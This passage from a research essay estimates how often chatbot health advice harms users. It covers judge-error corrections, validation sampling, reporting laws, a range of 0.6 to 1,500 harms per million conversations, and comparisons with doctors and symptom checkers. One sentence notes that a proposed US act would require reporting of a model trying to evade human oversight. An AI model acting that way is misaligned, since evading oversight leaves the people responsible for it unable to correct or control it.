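flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

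Solving for the true rate gives the correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, which is 1%.

The corrected harm rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the true specificity is 95% but researchers assume 96%, they get a harm rate of 2.2% instead of 1%. If they assume 94%, they get a negative rate, which is impossible. To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, they would need clinicians to grade about 7,300 safe conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator gets close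 to zero.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reported that about 22% of donated health conversations were high-risk, without measuring their judge's sensitivity or specificity. The same 22% could come from very different true rates:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate behind a flagged share of 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 3% |
| 60% | 95% | 31% |

A specificity of 80% is plausible even for a modern model because the judge graded each reply separately, and one bad score was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 23% of safe five-reply conversations (1 − 0.95^5). Researchers who count conversations rather than replies therefore have to measure the judge's accuracy on whole conversations.

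Judges can also miss problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. It caught only about a fifth of the types of defect, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. When a judge misses this much, a measured rate of zero is almost useless for estimating the true rate.

The conversations used to check a judge should also be randomly sampled in the same way as the ones it grades. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that error rates measured on a convenient test set can be wrong for real content, for example because risky content is harder to grade. A judge that grades textbook emergencies accurately may make more mistakes on a rambling chat about tiredness.

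For rare events, using the judge as a first filter is probably better than relying on the formula. In the example, clinicians could read all 585 flagged conversations and find the 90 unsafe ones, then read a random 1,000 of the 9,415 that the judge passed. If all of those were safe, the judge would have missed at most about 28 unsafe conversations by the 3/n rule, so the true rate would be between 0.9% and 1.2%. Clinicians would need to read fewer than 1,600 conversations instead of 10,000. At least two should read each conversation, because clinicians disagree about what is unsafe.

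### Models change before the studies appear

By the time results from studies of chatbot advice are public, most people are using different models. Luettgau and colleagues ran their trial in July 2025 with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The Oxford trial tested its chatbots in late 2024 and appeared in 2026. The Fitbit study collected data until April 2026, and the simplest version of its chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

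Larger trials take longer, so the model is more likely to change before they finish. Recruiting 23,500 people for each of two groups, at 1,000 people a week, would take almost 11 months, and the company might replace the model several times in that period. Researchers could instead test access to ChatGPT, whatever model it runs on that day, and record the version each person used. The result would describe the product people have, but it would be an average over several models.

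The unsafe share u can change as soon as a new model is released, but how people describe their symptoms and whether they follow the advice probably change more slowly. Researchers could therefore test each new model on a fixed set of real questions within days of its release, while running slower studies of what people do with the answers. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* proposes regular audits after release to catch models that have become less safe.

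Asking a new model the questions that users asked an old one works well for a single answer but less well for a conversation. If the new model asks a follow-up question that the old one didn't, nobody knows what the user would have replied. Researchers also need to check the judge again, because a judge that was accurate for one model's answers may be less accurate for another's.

### What reporting laws would collect

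Companies could count many harms as they happen, and some lawmakers want to require it. The Senate bill, which comes closest to covering harm from advice, would require chatbot companies to report "material adverse incidents" every year to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the National Institutes of Health. These are incidents involving a crisis or a high-stakes decision. High-stakes decisions include seeking or stopping medical care, moving money, writing a will and arranging guardianship. Most lawsuits and household repairs would not count as high-stakes unless the FTC added them.

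Each report would give the number of incidents by type and, where the company already knew it, by the user's age group, and would describe how the company had responded. The two agencies would publish combined, anonymous figures at least once a year, so outside researchers would see totals but not conversations. The bill lets the FTC define a "material adverse incident". The reports would count unsafe answers if the FTC defined it as a dangerous answer, but if the definition required an injury, companies would know only about the injuries that users mentioned or complained about. According to LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026), the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 23 July.

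California already has a law, but it protects only children. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September, according to Brinsa's *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (2026). It requires companies to set up a way to report incidents, overseen by the state's attorney general, and to submit to independent audits (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes an earlier version that covered physical, financial and psychological harm. Under that version, people who reported an incident could read other people's reports. The audits would go to the attorney general, who would have to keep them confidential but could share them with government agencies, public prosecutors and researchers under confidentiality agreements. Approved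 researchers could also apply for anonymous, combined audit data.

The same analysis lists the industry's objections. TechNet, a trade group, argued that outside audits are expensive, expose trade secrets and don't necessarily make products safer. It also pointed out that the yearly reports on suicide and self-harm required by an earlier California law don't begin until July 2027, so nobody yet knows whether that law works. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that making companies publish internal risk assessments could discourage them from writing honest ones and lead to lawsuits.

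A company that looks hard for harm will find more of it than one that doesn't, so published totals could make the careful company look worse. Keeping the raw reports confidential would reduce that problem, and so would requiring every company to search a random sample of conversations in the same way. Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for start-ups.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies also want state rules to exempt some of their main products. If general assistants were exempt, a reporting law would miss most of the advice people get. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act would also miss harm from ordinary advice, such as a wrong dose. PYMNTS reports that the act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight.

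#### Reports from users

Other proposals rely on reports from the people affected. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients and doctors report side effects of medicines, to cover mental health harm from AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting people's reports of harm from a particular AI system and analysing them together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to existing reporting systems for vaccines, cars and aircraft.

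Incident reports can reveal a new danger quickly, such as when 20 people describe the same wrong dose in a week. They are a poor measure of how common the danger is, because most harm goes unreported and publicity changes who reports. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025, while their own estimate of the number of such conversations rose by only two thirds.

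Vaccine safety researchers have the same problem with voluntary reports, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also compares the medical records of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Nothing similar exists for chatbots.

Another gap in the Senate bill is that companies would report the number of incidents but not the number of people who had asked for advice, so nobody could calculate a harm rate. Reporting this number should take little extra work, because the bill already requires chatbots to detect when someone is seeking guidance on a high-stakes decision.

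## What range of harm rates fits the evidence?

Chatbot health advice could plausibly harm anywhere from 0.6 to 1,500 people per million conversations. That range comes from published figures for two of the three shares in the formula and a guess for the third:

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share (u) | 1% | 20% | Measured, in the UK trial and in donated ChatGPT conversations |
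| Share of unsafe answers that people follow (f) | 60% | 75% | Measured in the UK trial, but on advice that had passed a filter |
| Chance of harm once followed (h) | 0.01% | 1% | Assumed |
| Harms per million conversations | 0.6 | 1,500 | Calculated |

At the low end, 10,000 of a million conversations contain an unsafe answer, 6,000 users act on it, and one in 10,000 of those users is harmed. At the high end, 200,000 conversations contain an unsafe answer, 150,000 users act on it, and one in 100 of those users is harmed.

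The high result is 2,500 times the low one. The unsafe share of advice accounts for a factor of 20, how often people follow it for 1.25, and the chance of harm for 100. Even perfect data on what chatbots advise and what people do with it would therefore leave a hundredfold range. Middle values for the three inputs (5%, 60% and 0.1%) give 30 harms per million, but this isn't a best estimate, because the 0.1% is also a guess.

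### What could move the inputs

The 5% is the low end of the unsafe share that physicians found when they graded answers for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. Better models and correcting for an LLM judge's false alarms would lower that share, while taking users' medical histories into account would raise it. Using the 44.9% that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found for users who had disclosed health details would put the top of the range at about 3,400 per million.

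How often people follow the advice affects the range much less. In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when they had discussed health (73.0%) than careers (64.8%). Using the lower rate for chatbot advice from Yun and Bickmore's survey, 48.4%, would lower the bottom of the range from 0.6 to about 0.5.

The closest evidence on the chance of harm comes from an older kind of tool, the symptom checker, which asks set questions and recommends a level of care. In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024), 2,543 patients at a Swiss hospital entered their symptoms into one. Doctors on a first panel thought its advice was not urgent enough in 210 cases, and two more doctors agreed in 50 of those. Five others then read the hospital's discharge reports and judged whether the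 advice was likely to have put the patient at risk. They never all agreed that it had, but a majority thought so in four cases.

Four out of 210 is about 2%, and these patients were ill enough to go to hospital. They were already there, so nobody came to harm by following the advice. (The first author founded and runs the company that makes the tool, though independent researchers did most of the work.)

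Doctors' mistakes suggest a much higher figure. Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, found that 37% of the missed diagnoses in English general practice led to moderate or severe avoidable harm. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* cites a US government review that estimated emergency departments make over 7 million diagnostic errors a year, and that about 5% of these errors (350,000) lead to serious harm.

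These percentages are high partly because they only count patients who had the disease. An answer about a headache and stiff neck that leaves out meningitis is unsafe for everyone who asks, but most of them don't have meningitis. The chance of harm from an unsafe answer should therefore be well below 5%. But 1% isn't a firm upper limit, and if the chance were 5%, the top of the range would be 7,500 per million.

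### Would anyone notice?

Americans probably have one to three billion health conversations with chatbots a year. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, reports a KFF poll in which 29% of adults used chatbots for health information at least monthly. That is about 78 million people, or almost a billion conversations a year if each has one a month. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* reports a Rock Health survey in which 32% of adults used chatbots for health, and 64% of those users asked health questions at least weekly. At one conversation a week each, those weekly users alone would have nearly three billion a year.

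With two billion conversations, the range looks like this:

| Harms per million conversations | Harms per year in the US | Share of emergency visits, if each harm led to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,200 | 0.001% |
| 30 | 60,000 | 0.05% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 2.3% |

Hospitals could easily miss 60,000 harms among 130 million emergency visits a year. Their routine records don't identify the 350,000 serious harms from misdiagnosis in emergency departments, so researchers had to estimate that number. US poison centres handle roughly two million cases a year, so if 1% of the 60,000 harms were poisonings, the extra 600 cases would go unnoticed.

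If all three million harms at the top of the range were serious, they would outnumber the serious harms from emergency misdiagnosis by more than eight to one, and doctors would surely be seeing chatbot injuries every week. That figure is believable only if most of the harms are mild, such as a rash that lasts longer than it should.

The bottom of the range doesn't match the public record either. It implies 1,200 harms a year, far more than the handful of case reports and the few lawsuits by patients or their families, two of which Tanatarova describes. Either almost all the harm goes unrecorded, or the true rate is below 0.6 per million.

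#### Could "one in four" be true?

Martin's survey, in which a quarter of health users reported a serious problem, is hard to fit into this range. At 1,500 harms per million conversations, a user would need about 190 conversations to reach a 25% chance of harm. At one conversation a week, that would take nearly four years, longer than ChatGPT had existed when the survey came out. At 30 harms per million, it would take about 9,600 conversations.

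Martin's figure of a quarter is almost certainly too high as a rate of injury or illness. If a quarter of users had been injured or made ill, more than 5% of the health users surveyed by Kikuchi and colleagues would presumably have called the information unhelpful. The figure could still be right if "serious problem" includes a bad fright, a wasted week or an argument with a doctor.

### How often do doctors cause harm?

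Doctors make enough mistakes that a chatbot could be safer than a doctor and still not be safe. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues had pairs of GPs review the records of 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices, including at least nine months of follow-up. They found a missed chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 89 consultations (4.3%). If 37% of those led to moderate or severe harm, the rate would be about 16,000 harms per million consultations, ten times the top of the range for chatbots.

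But another English study estimated a far lower rate in general practice: 35.6 significant, probably avoidable harms per 100,000 patients a year. The same team later repeated this estimate in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*. Patients in England average about six consultations a year, so that is about 60 harms per million consultations.

The two estimates differ more than 250-fold, although both teams could read the medical records. This is partly because the lower estimate covers only significant harm, while the higher one includes moderate harm, such as long distress that leads to unnecessary sick leave. In 40 of the 89 missed diagnoses, both reviewers thought a mistake was only "possible". Working separately, the reviewers had agreed on just 35 of the 207 consultations that either of them flagged.

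The ranges for doctors and chatbots therefore overlap, and neither can be called safer on this evidence. GPs also see sicker people. The patients in the higher estimate averaged 2.8 long-term conditions, while many chatbot users only ask for general information.

Someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice might not have received the right treatment even if they had gone to hospital. According to *Framing diagnostic error*, an estimated 5.7% of US emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, and 0.3% of patients (3,000 per million) suffer serious, preventable harm as a result. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, studied 302,837 emergency hospital admissions of older and disabled Americans. In about 3.2%, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days, and those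 patients were more likely to die.

### Search engines, symptom checkers and no advice

Web search, the most common alternative to a chatbot, isn't clearly safer or more dangerous. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users were about as likely to choose the wrong level of care as people without chatbots, who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. But the group without chatbots had 1.57 times the odds of naming one of the more serious conditions that could explain the symptoms.

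Symptom checkers vary enormously. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of 19 studies, found that individual apps chose the right level of care in anywhere from 11.5% to 90.0% of cases. On average, accuracy depended heavily on the type of case:

| Correct level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople without help |
|---|---|---|---|
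| Emergencies | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-urgent cases that need a doctor | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care cases | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models in the review were GPT-4 and others from the same period, and they recognised emergencies no better than people did on their own. The main difference was that the models told almost everyone to see a doctor, including people who could have looked after themselves.

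Newer models probably do better in emergencies. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave ten invented cases to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the NHS 111 online symptom checker. Both chatbots caught all five emergencies. NHS 111 missed one, but a difference of one case in five is very weak evidence that the chatbots are better.

The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how people fare without advice. People deciding alone failed to recognise about a third of emergencies. But they were judging written descriptions, and someone in severe pain may need less persuading to call an ambulance.

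### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence from real patients comes from *Directional AI Advice*, an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, the researchers offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors, and compared 11,666 visits. The chatbot usually warned about the risks of medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests freely.

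Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription (from a baseline of 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from 23%). They were also 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though that difference could be due to chance. Overprescribing is common in China, so fewer prescriptions may well have been good for patients, but some could have gone without a medicine they needed. The researchers decline to say whether patients were better off overall.

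The experiment found no sign of worse health in the short term, but it could hardly have detected the harm rates discussed here. Patients used the chatbot before 998 visits, so even at 1,500 harms per million, only one or two harms would be expected. Everyone in the comparison also saw a doctor, who could correct bad advice.

Other evidence of benefit relies on what users say. Raynes and Maese report that 22% of Gallup's recent users said AI had helped them catch a health issue earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Some are surely right, but nobody checked their medical records. An "issue" could be anything from cancer to a vitamin deficiency, and an avoided test might have found something.

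### What would people have done otherwise?

Some researchers see a large, hidden safety problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that failures happen in private conversations, where doctors, relatives and regulators can't see them, and that chatbot health advice needs the kind of monitoring that medicines get after approval.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. He told Riddle that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, recommends using them before or after an appointment but discourages using them to decide whether something is an emergency.

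Both sides can accept the same unsafe share. They differ mainly in what they assume the chatbot replaces. Suppose 100 people have a medical emergency and ask a chatbot that wrongly reassures 8% of them, the rate for ChatGPT-5.5 in the July 2026 test of lung questions. Everyone describes their symptoms fully and does what the chatbot suggests:

| Without the chatbot | Would have got help in time | Delayed by the chatbot | Sent in time by the chatbot | Net effect |
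|---|---|---|---|---|
| They decide alone | 68 | 5 | 29 | 24 fewer delays |
| They phone a nurse | 98 | 8 | 2 | 6 more delays |

The 68 comes from the review of laypeople's decisions, and the 98 is hypothetical. In the first row, the chatbot delays care for five people who would have gone to hospital, so gross harm is above zero. But it also sends in 29 who would have stayed at home, so net harm is negative. In the second row, the chatbot has the same error rate but makes the group worse off.

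Real benefits would probably be smaller than in the first row, because people leave out symptoms and don't always follow good advice, as the Oxford trial showed with older models.

Both situations are common. Of Gallup's recent users, 14% had skipped a visit, 16% couldn't get to a provider, and 14% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit. Of adults in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% gave cost as a reason, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Chatbots could therefore help many poorer users while harming some people who stop calling a good doctor.

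Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a missing referral does the most damage where doctors are hard to reach, because nobody else is likely to catch the mistake. But patients there also have the most to gain from a correct answer, so poverty doesn't settle the argument.

### Why health, money, law and home need separate rates

The range of 0.6 to 1,500 applies only to health. No study has measured how often ordinary legal or household answers are unsafe, and the rate at which people follow advice varies by subject. In NerdWallet's survey, only 27% of those who had asked a chatbot about money had acted on its advice. The alternatives to using a chatbot also vary. Simulated savers did well by following a chatbot's advice throughout their lives, but that result can't be applied to someone who uses one instead of an immigration lawyer.

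A combined rate would also hide the worst harms. Anthropic found that 27% of its guidance conversations were about health and 11% about personal finance. Suppose health advice injures 30 people per million conversations, and financial advice leads to a small penalty or fee for 3,000 people per million. The combined rate for the two topics would be about 890 per million, and 98% of the harms would be financial. Doubling the injuries would raise the combined rate by only about 2%.
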